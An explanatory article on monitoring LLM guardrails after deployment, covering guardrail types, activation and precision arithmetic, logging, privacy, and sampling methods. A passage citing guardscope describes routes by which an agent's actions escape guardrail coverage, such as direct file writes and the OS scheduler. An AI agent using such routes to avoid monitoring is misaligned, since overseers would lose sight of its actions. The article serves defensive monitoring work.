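# Monitoring LLM Guardrails After Deployment: Sampling, Activation Tracking and Incident Reporting

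## What guardrails do and why they are watched after launch

A large language model (LLM) generates text in reply to text, and organisations that build products on one usually surround it with other software. Some of that software consists of guardrails, which check inputs or outputs against a written policy and block, alter, reroute or flag whatever breaks it. The organisation that runs the product is the operator. The company that supplies the model, often a different one, is the provider, and both may run guardrails on the same conversation. Guardrails let some forbidden material through and stop some harmless material, and the amounts change over time. Operators monitor guardrails after deployment to find out the current amounts.

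Providers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues judge current training too fragile to rely on alone. Written instructions to the model, or prompts, also have limits. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, added a check on the model's answers because red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, had found problems that the team did not believe better prompts could fix (*Output guardrails*, 2024). Layering safeguards so that no single failure decides the outcome is called defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes it as the strategy developers are adopting.

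### Where a guardrail sits

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, supports checks at four points. Any application can have checks on the user's input before it reaches the model and on the finished output before it reaches the user. Agents, which are applications whose model can call tools such as a database or a payment system, can also have checks on the tool calls they propose and on the content the tools return.

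A check on outputs alone can pass an answer that looks innocent without its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in an earlier system from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. That system judged inputs and outputs separately, and its replacement judges the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Testers trying to break the two systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old one and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half as many per query, though the ratio is rough because the new system had only two findings. An input and the application's response together make up an exchange, which is the natural unit to log, sample and judge.

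A guardrail's placement also determines which actions it can never catch. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent can act and work out which of them a control covers from each of eight positions. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers checks the calls that pass through it, but not an agent that writes a file directly or hands a job to the operating system's scheduler. By their analysis, no control above the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers five of the 15 routes. Their test runs exercised only four routes, so most of these findings rest on reasoning about the designs. Monitoring in the kernel covers nearly everything but records no message content, which leaves little to judge an action by. An action that never reaches the guardrail leaves no entry in the guardrail's own records, so reviewing those records will not reveal it.

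Configuration can create a similar gap. On Foundry, a guardrail that the operator assigns to an agent fully replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so strict settings on the model don't apply to an agent with a looser guardrail.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and probes

The simplest guardrail is a rule, such as a list of banned phrases or a pattern that matches anything shaped like a card number. Rules are fast and predictable, but a user can often get past one by rephrasing.

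A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score text for, say, violence. The guardrail fires when the score passes a set threshold. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It reports that a classifier fine-tuned for particular agents did well on those agents but worse on unfamiliar ones, and needed periodic retraining as the policy changed. The system instead uses a judge model, a language model that receives the text and a plain-language policy and decides whether the text breaks the policy. Databricks, which also offers guardrails of this kind, argues that a judge can tell a real violation from a news report or a piece of fiction on the same subject. However, this requires running a second model on every message. Uber limits the delay by having the judge produce a single token, allow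 or block. Operators also use judge models outside live traffic to label exchanges sampled for review.

A probe avoids the second model. While a language model processes a message it computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a probe is a small classifier that works on those lists. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe takes the list x for each of the n tokens, multiplies it by a fixed list of weights w, and averages:

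score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The probe flags a prompt if its score is above a threshold. It uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. But when the score is an average over all tokens, twenty harmful tokens in a prompt of 50,000 barely change it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and they redesigned the probe to pick out the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens.

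Developers also combine checks that use little compute with checks that use more. Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases in between, about 8 percent of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Cunningham and colleagues run a probe on all traffic and use a second stage, which needs more compute, only on what the probe flags.

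A guardrail activation is one occasion on which a guardrail fires. Researchers also use "activations" to mean the numbers inside a neural network, as in "activation probes". A guardrail activation need not involve those numbers, since a guardrail can be a rule that fires when it matches a banned phrase.

### What happens when it fires

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three responses that customers can choose from. Blocking replaces the text with a standard message. Masking, a form of redaction, replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME} and lets the rest through. Detecting reports what the guardrail found without changing the text. An operator can use this last option to run a guardrail in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. This is a good way to test a new version before it affects users.

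Rerouting sends a request to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a request that sets off the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. OpenAI has rerouted conversations that show signs of acute distress to models it considers better suited to them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning are blocked rather than rerouted, and the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can set one off.

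These differences affect any later count. An operator that counts only refusals leaves out every masked phone number and every rerouted request.

### Four outcomes, and three numbers

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about orders and medicines. Its policy forbids, among other things, giving personal dosing advice and disclosing another customer's records. The assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges a month, and 2,000 of them break the policy. These count as violations whether or not a guardrail catches them, and their share of all exchanges, 0.2 percent, is called the prevalence. The guardrail catches 1,800 of the violations and also stops 2,994 harmless exchanges.

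| | Guardrail fires | Guardrail does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 1,800 caught (true positives) | 200 missed violations (false negatives) | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 2,994 false blocks (false positives) | 995,006 rightly passed (true negatives) | 998,000 |
| Total | 4,794 activations | 995,206 passed | 1,000,000 |

The activation rate is the share of all exchanges on which the guardrail fires, 4,794 out of 1,000,000, or about 0.48 percent. Precision is the share of activations that were right, 1,800 out of 4,794, or about 37.5 percent. Recall is the share of violations caught, 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90 percent.

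The guardrail stops only 0.3 percent of harmless exchanges, but its precision is just 37.5 percent, which means that roughly five in eight activations are false alarms. Precision is low because there are 499 harmless exchanges for every violation, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct activations. Accuracy can be misleading too. This guardrail decides correctly 99.68 percent of the time, while one that never activated would be correct 99.8 percent of the time.

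The same arithmetic undermines figures from test sets. In the main comparison that Pal and colleagues ran, about half the messages deserved blocking, and their strongest version reached a precision of 96.3 percent while wrongly blocking 3.6 percent of legitimate messages. With those error rates on the pharmacy's traffic, it would produce some 36,000 false blocks a month and a precision of about 5 percent. (In production, Uber puts its false-block rate below 1 percent.)

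A guardrail that lets fewer attacks through tends to block more legitimate requests. The smallest judge model that Uber tried let through 11 percent of a set of generic attacks but approved only 49 to 67 percent of legitimate requests, depending on the test set. The model Uber deployed let through 15 percent of the attacks and approved 99 to 100 percent of the legitimate requests.

Better engineering can improve on both counts, up to a point. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. A ban on listed phrasings meets that condition, but idealised policies about whether a statement is true, or what a piece of code will do when it runs, do not. Every guardrail for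 those policies is wrong about infinitely many strings. The theorem sets no minimum average error, so a guardrail may still be right nearly all the time in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such policies with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, which is of little use unless somebody measures the actual error rate.

The pharmacy's logs supply only the bottom row of the table, 4,794 activations and 995,206 exchanges that passed. Filling in the rest requires judging individual exchanges. Pal and colleagues likewise say that the block rates on their own dashboards help to pick out cases for investigation but are not estimates of error. Published activation rates need the same caution. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system in shadow mode on production traffic and found a rate of 0.05 percent, against 0.38 percent for its predecessor.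 Taken alone, that fall could mean fewer false blocks or more missed violations. Separate testing supports the first explanation, because in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no single attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions, but a session can hold many exchanges, so that figure is not comparable with either of the other two.

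### Why a test before launch is not enough

Suppose the pharmacy measured the guardrail's recall at 90 percent before launch. That figure applies to the test inputs and the versions of the guardrail and model used that week.

Users make requests that nobody planned for, so Uber starts each guardrail in shadow mode and adds legitimate uses that its first specification left out. Attackers also study existing guardrails. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of jailbreak (prompting strategies for getting around safeguards) that defeated classifiers with promising early results. A jailbreak detector loses accuracy as new attacks appear unless it is updated. The application changes too, as developers give it new prompts, tools and data sources.

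Policies change, and sometimes the provider changes them. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, and in August 2026 it reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related reroutes in its own testing. The new classifier reached Anthropic's own products on 6 August, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. An operator building on the model could have seen its biology activations fall sharply with no change in its users' behavior. The date of the drop would have depended on where the operator bought access.

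Even when nothing in the system changes, the same input can produce different outputs. If a type of question draws a forbidden answer once in 500 tries, a tester who asks it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but if ten thousand customers ask it in a month, about twenty will get a forbidden answer.

### What monitoring covers

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official account of the field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous. It covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, including guardrails, but not wider questions such as how fast a country adopts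 AI.

They began with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop quotations by theme, and the excerpts from the literature went into the same scheme of six categories. The result is a map of what practitioners measure and struggle with. It does not test which methods work, and Rao and colleagues describe best practice as nascent. Guardrail monitoring touches five of the six categories directly:

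| Category | NIST's question | What guardrail monitoring contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Precision and recall over time |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Whether the check ran, and how much delay it added |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | False blocks and users' complaints about them |
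| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Jailbreaks caught and missed |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Violations of rules that the policy takes from law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Little, beyond single cases that point to a wider harm |

The practitioners also raised privacy, the right frequency of checks and weak incentives to do the work at all.

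For the pharmacy, monitoring consists of three practices. Sampling, in which people or judge models review a selection of exchanges, is used to estimate how many violations occur and how many the guardrail missed among the 995,206 exchanges it passed. Activation tracking shows how often the guardrail fires, on what, and how many of the 4,794 activations were right. Incident reporting establishes what happened in a particular case, such as a missed violation that gave a customer a dangerous dose, and who needs to know and act.

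## What is recorded for each exchange, and the limits privacy sets

Sampling, activation tracking and incident reporting all depend on what the operator recorded at the time. If the pharmacy doesn't record which version of its policy applied in September, there may be no way to find out in November.

Suppose a customer has missed a dose of a painkiller and asks the pharmacy's assistant whether she can take double tonight. The assistant tells her that she can. That is personal dosing advice, which the policy forbids, but the guardrail on outputs lets it through. A useful record of that check would look something like this:

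| Field | Example | Later question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange ID | ex-48213 | Which other records belong to this exchange? |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Did the problem start before or after a release? |
| Application | Web assistant | Does the problem affect one product or all of them? |
| Guardrail and rule | Output check, version 5; rule D2, personal dosing advice | Which rule is missing violations or blocking harmless answers? |
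| Score | 0.64 | How close was the guardrail to firing? |
| Threshold | 0.70 | Would a different setting have caught it? |
| Decision | Pass | What share of exchanges does the guardrail fire on? |
| Action taken | Answer delivered | What did the customer see? |
| Policy version | 12 | Did the policy forbid this answer at the time? |
| Model and prompt version | Model release of 1 October; prompt 31 | Did a change to the application cause the failure? |
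| Latency | 85 milliseconds | Is the check slowing the service down? |
| Session token | s-90c7 | Do many suspicious exchanges come from one person? |
| Link to content | Stored text, due for deletion on 3 December | Was the decision right? |

The decision and the action need separate fields because they differ in shadow mode, where the guardrail fires but the customer still gets the answer. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, the reference page for the call that runs a Bedrock guardrail, also lists separate values for whether a filter detected something and what the guardrail did about it.

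The model that answers may also differ from the one the application requested, as when a provider reroutes a request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for logs and other operational data, defines a field for each in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The document's example is a request for "gpt-4" answered by "gpt-4-0613". An operator that logs only the general name may not notice when the provider points that name to a newer release.

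Not every guardrail service provides a version number to log. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service in which the application lists the checks it wants in each request, gets numeric scores back and decides what to do with them. Developers have no guardrail versions to manage, so the operator has to log its own checks and thresholds instead.

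### Passes and scores

An operator that saves only activations would have 4,794 records from the pharmacy's month and no record of the painkiller answer or any other missed violation. It also couldn't calculate an activation rate, because it wouldn't know the total number of checks. Saving the passes as well takes little storage. One check on each input and one on each output makes at most two million records a month, or two gigabytes at a kilobyte per record without the text.

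By default, guardrails often still report more about activations than about other exchanges. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), Bedrock normally returns details only of what a guardrail detected. For a harmless message, the application receives the action "NONE" and an empty assessment. The operator can request full results, which add entries for filters that detected nothing, but this option does not cover word lists or custom patterns.

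The decision field also needs a third value, such as "not run", so that operators can tell a pass from a check that never ran. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* explains that when Bedrock throttles a guardrail request, turning it away to limit traffic, it counts the request separately and not as an invocation or an error. Whether the unchecked message then reaches the customer depends on how the developers wrote the application. A check can also be partial, and Bedrock's response includes both the number of characters the guardrail examined and the total.

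Recording scores lets an operator test a threshold change on past traffic. Suppose 3,000 of the pharmacy's passed exchanges scored at least 0.60 but below the threshold of 0.70. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would have raised activations from 4,794 to 7,794. A reviewer would still have to check those 3,000 exchanges to learn how many were violations, but the pharmacy can find them in the log. If it had recorded only verdicts, it would have to run the guardrail again on every text, which is possible only if it kept the texts.

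Some guardrails don't provide a usable score. Bedrock's content filters report confidence as none, low, medium or high, while its check on whether an answer matches the source material returns a numeric score and a threshold. A judge model that outputs only "allow" or "block" provides no score unless the operator also saves the probability the model assigned to that word. Scores from different versions of a guardrail may not be comparable, because retraining can change what a given score means.

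### Joining the records into a trace

Answering the painkiller question might involve a web server, an input guardrail, a search of medicine leaflets, the model, a lookup in the order database and an output guardrail, each of which may write its own log. A trace connects these steps through timed records called spans, one for each operation. All the spans from one request share a trace ID. Each span also includes the ID of its parent, the operation that started it, so an engineer can reconstruct which operation called which even if the machines' clocks are out of sync. A conversation ID links requests in the same conversation.

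OpenTelemetry's conventions give standard names to the fields in spans for model calls, tool calls and document searches, but they require few of these fields. The span for each model call must include the operation type and the provider's name, as well as a conversation ID if one is available. An application that manages its own chat history may have to add the ID itself. Developers also have to write the logging for any tool call that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover.

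The conventions' list of named operations does not include a guardrail check, but Microsoft's own OpenTelemetry package has a span for one. The package places each guardrail span beneath the model or tool call that the guardrail protects, and one call can have several such spans.

These formats are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August, according to Wang (2026) on the website of the software company TrueFoundry. If a team updates one service before another, the same field can have two names, and a dashboard that searches for only one will undercount without showing an error.

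Tracing systems also commonly discard most traces to save money. Many decide which to keep at the start of a request, before any guardrail has run, so they can't selectively keep traces of requests that trigger one. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends making available for this early decision include the operation, the provider and the requested model, but no guardrail result. An operator that needs complete counts should either store guardrail records separately or wait until each request has finished before deciding whether to discard its trace.

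Rao and colleagues report that fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure hinders operational monitoring. Their workshop participants described the problem, and their literature review suggests that agents make it worse. When many agents run at once, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

### What the cloud services record

Logs can be fragmented even within one cloud. Bedrock gives the most detailed account of a guardrail's decision in its response to the application, and the application has to save it. The CloudWatch metrics track requests, interventions, errors and delays, and can be broken down by input or output and by guardrail version. They contain no text and do not identify individual exchanges.

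Bedrock can also log the full text of requests and responses, along with the time, the model and a request ID. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that this logging is off by default and the records go to storage in the customer's own account. The record has no dedicated field for a prompt version or a guardrail decision, but the caller can attach tags, which are a sensible place for an exchange ID and a prompt version. The logging covers only one of Bedrock's endpoints (the addresses to which applications send requests), so a team that moves its application to another endpoint can lose these logs while the application keeps working. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records guardrail calls only if the customer configures it to, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*.

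Google Cloud's *Configure logging* describes two logging switches for Model Armor, Google's equivalent guardrail service. One records changes to the templates that hold the filters and thresholds, which helps show who changed a setting and when. The other records the full content of prompts and responses. For models on Google's Vertex AI platform, Google Cloud puts the text and the guardrail's results in the same log, so an operator that wants only the results would have to remove the text or write its own record.

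### Keeping the text without exposing the customer

A reviewer needs the text to decide whether the painkiller answer broke the policy, but the text might also contain the customer's name, address and medical history. OpenTelemetry recommends that software not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it suggests keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a reference in the trace. Engineers can then study delays and activation rates without access to the conversations, while a small group of reviewers can read them. The operator can log each time a reviewer opens a conversation.

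Redaction removes personal details before storage, but it is easy to undo by accident. In one of AWS's examples, a guardrail replaces the name Zaid with {NAME} in the text. The same response also lists "ZAID" as the match, so an application that saves the whole response stores the name the guardrail masked.

Automated redaction also misses private information that doesn't look like an identifier. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations that found tools for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive content in sexually explicit storytelling. Similarly, a pharmacy customer who writes "my husband doesn't know I take this" reveals something private without giving a name or number.

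Heavy redaction can also hide the violation. If the assistant discloses another customer's records and the log replaces both people's names with {NAME}, a reviewer can't tell that two people are involved. Using {NAME_1} and {NAME_2} consistently within a conversation preserves that distinction. Similarly, a reviewer may need the patient's age to judge how dangerous an answer to a dosing question was.

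Replacing account numbers with random tokens lets an operator connect repeated attempts by one person without storing that person's identity. However, Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which found that timestamps and activity details could help a third party identify users, even when an identifier reveals nothing by itself. Changing the tokens every month reduces that risk, but it also prevents the operator from linking an attacker's attempts before and after the change. Clio, an Anthropic tool that reports patterns across many conversations, avoids showing analysts individual users but gives them less detail.

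Another way to reduce exposure is to keep less text. The pharmacy could keep the text of every activation and a random 1 percent of passes, or about 14,750 texts a month out of a million. On average, though, the sample would include only two of the 200 missed violations, and the text of the other 198 would be lost. A compromise is to keep everything for a few days, so that staff can look into complaints that arrive quickly, and only the selected texts after that. Pal and colleagues report that Uber similarly samples and redacts the content it keeps, restricts access to it, and deletes it after a limited period.

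The operator has to choose a deletion period for each kind of data. In the example record, the pharmacy deletes the text after 30 days. If the customer complains on day 45, the pharmacy can still see that the answer scored 0.64 and was sent, but not what it said. Keeping the records without text for a year or more allows long-term comparisons at less risk to customers, and the operator can suspend deletion for an exchange under investigation. The operator also has to make sure that deletion happens on schedule. For instance, AWS says that once Bedrock's invocation logging is turned on, the logs are stored until the operator deletes the logging configuration.

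### What the operator and the provider can each see

When different companies run the application and the model, neither has the whole record. The table shows how the record is usually divided when an operator runs its own guardrails and calls a provider's model over the internet.

| Information | Operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| The user's account and order history | Yes | Only what the operator sends |
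| Inputs blocked before they reach the model | Yes | No |
| Text sent to the model, and its reply | Yes, and later if it keeps logs | While handling the request, and later if it retains the text |
| The answer after the operator's output guardrail | Yes | No |
| Results from the provider's own guardrails | Only what the provider returns | Yes |
| Changes to the model or the provider's guardrails | Only what the provider discloses | Yes |
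| Similar attacks on other operators | No | Yes, within the data it retains |

A cloud company that hosts another developer's model adds a third party to this division. Rao and colleagues, quoting earlier work, write that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. A model's developer may not know how people use it unless the operator monitors that use and reports back. The operator may not be able to share its logs, because the law can require consent for passing on personal data and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Workshop participants also noted that staff may use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record of that use.

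Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to keep the text of requests and responses after handling them. A customer's medical details could then leak from fewer places, but the provider can't search old conversations for signs of misuse or help the operator reconstruct a failure. It can still run guardrails while it processes a request. Before signing, an operator should check whether the contract covers every endpoint and feature, whether the provider may keep text that its guardrails flag, and whether it keeps scores or other records after deleting the text.

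When the provider retains no data, the operator's own logs may be the only copy of an exchange, so an operator that also keeps no text will have nothing to review. When the provider does retain data, the operator should save the provider's request or response ID with its own record so that both companies can identify the same exchange without sending the conversation back and forth.

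## How exchanges are sampled and judged

When the pharmacy's assistant told a customer that she could double her painkiller dose, the system didn't flag it. Every missed violation is among the 995,206 exchanges that the guardrail passed, so the operator has to look there. Complaints reveal a few, but a customer who gets bad dosing advice often can't tell that it is bad. Human reviewers can't read a million exchanges a month, so operators read a sample.

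### What a random sample can show

Suppose a pharmacist reviews 2,000 passed exchanges drawn at random, each with the same chance of selection. Since 200 of the 995,206 are violations, the expected number in the sample is:

2,000 × 200 / 995,206 ≈ 0.4

The sample contains no violation two times out of three. The pharmacist would need to read about 14,900 exchanges to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. At a minute each, that would take about 250 hours.

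A sample with no missed violations still puts an upper limit on how common they are. If the true rate of missed violations is p, the chance of drawing n exchanges without finding one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 2,000 draws the limit is 0.15 percent, or about 1,490 missed violations in the month. The table applies the rule to four sample sizes and treats the number of violations the guardrail caught, 1,800, as known.

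| Passed exchanges reviewed | Missed violations expected | Chance of finding none | Upper limit on misses if none found | Lowest recall consistent with that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 90% | 5,970 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 67% | 1,490 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 37% | 600 | 75% |
| 14,900 | 3.0 | 5% | 200 | 90% |

A clean sample of 500 exchanges is therefore almost no evidence that the guardrail works. A guardrail with 90 percent recall would probably produce one, but so could a guardrail that misses three violations in four.

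The range is also wide when reviewers find only a few violations. Finding three in 14,900 exchanges gives an estimate of 200 missed violations, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 590, which puts recall between 75 and 98 percent. An estimate accurate to within 50 percent requires finding about 15 violations, which means reviewing more than 70,000 exchanges.

The operator has to draw the sample before deleting the text. One simple method is to give every exchange a random number as it enters the log and keep the text of those below a cutoff. Drawing whole conversations also captures the earlier messages that reviewers need, but violations cluster, and one persistent user may account for dozens. A thousand exchanges from fifty conversations therefore provide much less information than a thousand drawn separately, and the interval has to be wider. *On the limits and opportunities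 of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers, where comparisons drawn from one paper resemble each other. It computes its intervals by randomly redrawing whole papers, instead of single comparisons, 10,000 times. An operator could do the same with conversations or users.

A test set written to defeat the guardrail cannot replace this sample. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for one guardrail on 29 cases, 11 of them written to evade its published list of patterns. According to the paper, these figures describe how the guardrail fails and should not be read as rates for real traffic.

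### Reviewing the riskiest exchanges more heavily

Most exchanges that the pharmacy's guardrail allows are about late parcels and opening hours, so a reviewer will find more violations per hour among exchanges that nearly triggered it. Stratified sampling divides the exchanges into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

Suppose the pharmacy ranks its passed exchanges by guardrail score. The top 2 percent, or 19,904 exchanges, form a high-risk group, and the other 975,302 form a low-risk group. The painkiller answer is in the high-risk group. Unknown to the pharmacy, the high-risk group contains 150 of the 200 missed violations, and the low-risk group contains the other 50. The pharmacist reviews 1,000 exchanges from each group.

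| | High-risk group | Low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 19,904 | 975,302 |
| Missed violations (unknown to the pharmacy) | 150 | 50 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found | 8 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 8/1,000 × 19,904 ≈ 159 | 0 |
| Upper limit | about 310 | about 2,900 |

The estimate of 159 is fairly close to the true number, and the pharmacist has eight real cases to study, whereas a random sample of the same size would have produced 0.4 on average. But the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,000 × 975,302, or about 2,900, missed violations in the low-risk group. If that many existed, the guardrail's recall would be about 37 percent instead of the 92 percent implied by the estimate.

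The textbook margin of error does not show this. It depends on how much the labels vary within each group, and every label in the low-risk group is the same, so that group adds nothing to the margin. The formula gives 159, plus or minus 110. A dashboard that displays this interval makes the estimate for the low-risk group look certain, although the pharmacist has read only about one in a thousand of its exchanges.

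Targeted sampling is a good way to find violations, but only random sampling of the remaining exchanges can put an upper limit on how many it missed. Lowering that limit to 200 for the low-risk group would take about 14,600 reviews, nearly as many as the simple random sample needed. A sensible plan splits the reviews between likely violations and a random sample of the other exchanges. The random sample can accumulate over time. Reviewing 2,000 low-risk exchanges a month for a year and finding no violations would put the limit near 120 a month, provided the violation rate held steady.

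Some pipelines discard low-risk conversations before sampling. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude that might undermine users' own judgement, first used a small model to screen out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A validation test found that the screen kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign of the problem. The other 10 percent or so could not be counted, but this loss is tolerable because the researchers measured it. Without such a test, an operator that samples none of the discarded conversations doesn't know what they contain.

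### The weighted sample at Pinterest

When every exchange has its own score, sampling can be finer than a division into two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that gives every item its own chance of selection. The system has run daily for more than a year and measures the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy, so an image seen a million times counts for more than one seen twice. User reports are a poor guide to this share, since the two correlate only weakly across Pinterest's policies.

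Each item gets a sampling weight w, which determines its draw probability p:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

p = w / (sum of all the weights)

C is the number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant ε lets even an item with a very low score enter the sample.

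A sample drawn this way contains far too many violations, so the estimate has to undo the tilt. Y is 1 if a sampled item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and the sums run over the m sampled items:

estimate = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

Dividing by p means that an item ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. The risk score therefore influences which items get a label, but a bad score doesn't push the estimate up or down on average. The 95 percent interval comes from how far each item departs from the estimate:

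e = C × (Y − estimate) / p

variance ≈ Σ(e − mean of e)² / (m × (m − 1) × X²), where X is the mean of C / p

interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √variance

Uneven weights reduce precision, and Pinterest's dashboards show by how much with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa², where a = C / p

In the pharmacy's stratified sample, each reviewed exchange in the high-risk group stands for about 20 exchanges, and each one in the low-risk group for about 975. With those weights, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,040 from 2,000 reviews. Effective sample size is a poor guide on its own, however, because it doesn't reflect how many violations were found. Dobi and colleagues call the count of violations the binding quantity for rare policies and monitor it alongside effective sample size.

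Tilting the sample toward risky items makes estimates more precise, up to a point. In a simulated population where about 0.5 percent of items were violations, raising γ, the strength of the tilt, from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46 percent. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate. When the researchers made the risk scores worse, the estimates stayed within 0.3 percent of the truth on average, and the intervals widened by 27 to 63 percent. In production, weighting by risk put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone.

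Most of the savings come from having a language model do the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that it is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Pinterest now takes measurements daily that it used to take monthly or quarterly.

Several parts of this design suit a chat application. One user sees each exchange once, so C is always 1 and drops out of the formulas, leaving a weight based on the guardrail's score. Dividing by the draw probability still works, and so does Pinterest's method for drawing the sample from a stream. The method gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1 and a key of −log(U)/w, then keeps the m items with the smallest keys. A pharmacy could use it to select exchanges as they happen and discard the text of the rest.

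Other parts of Pinterest's method suit the pharmacy less well. Reviewers can usually judge a pinned image by itself, but they need the earlier conversation to judge a reply such as "Yes, that's fine". Pinterest also labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for a single policy, while the pharmacy handles only about 33,000 exchanges a day in total. Weighting will probably help less too. The guardrail misses a violation when it scores it too low, so its own scores are a weak guide to where the misses are. A score from a different model, or a signal such as the customer rephrasing the same question, may be a better guide.

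Weighting also doesn't solve the problem of the empty low-risk group. If a violation is very unlikely to be selected, most samples miss it and give an estimate that is too low, while the few that include it give one that is far too high. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports both errors in laboratory tests. Where the sampling covered the failures poorly, reweighted estimates fell far below a direct count, or far above it when a single rare failure appeared in the sample. But with the same number of labels, direct random sampling found no failures for most of the test targets.

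### Deciding what counts as a violation

These calculations assume that reviewers can label exchanges correctly. If the pharmacy's assistant quotes the leaflet's maximum dose to a customer who has just mentioned her kidney disease, reviewers may disagree about whether the reply is general information or the personal dosing advice that the policy forbids.

A written rubric reduces such disagreements by defining each rule and giving examples of responses that it permits and prohibits. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for signs of psychological risk in chatbot responses, used an interface that showed the human annotator one response at a time next to the relevant definition, permissible and impermissible examples, and documented exceptions. The model that judged the same responses received the same specifications. This matters when comparing their judgments, since a person and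 a model working from different rules will disagree even if neither makes a mistake.

Pharmacists should review answers to dosing questions, because a lay reader can't tell a safe answer from an unsafe one. Experts can still disagree, however. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians rated responses to users with serious mental health problems as desirable or undesirable, and agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. These conversations were deliberately difficult, and clinicians would presumably agree more often on everyday ones, but the violations a guardrail misses are likely to be difficult too.

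Raw agreement can also look impressive for no good reason. Two reviewers who each flag one exchange in a thousand, entirely at random, will agree on 99.8 percent of exchanges. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

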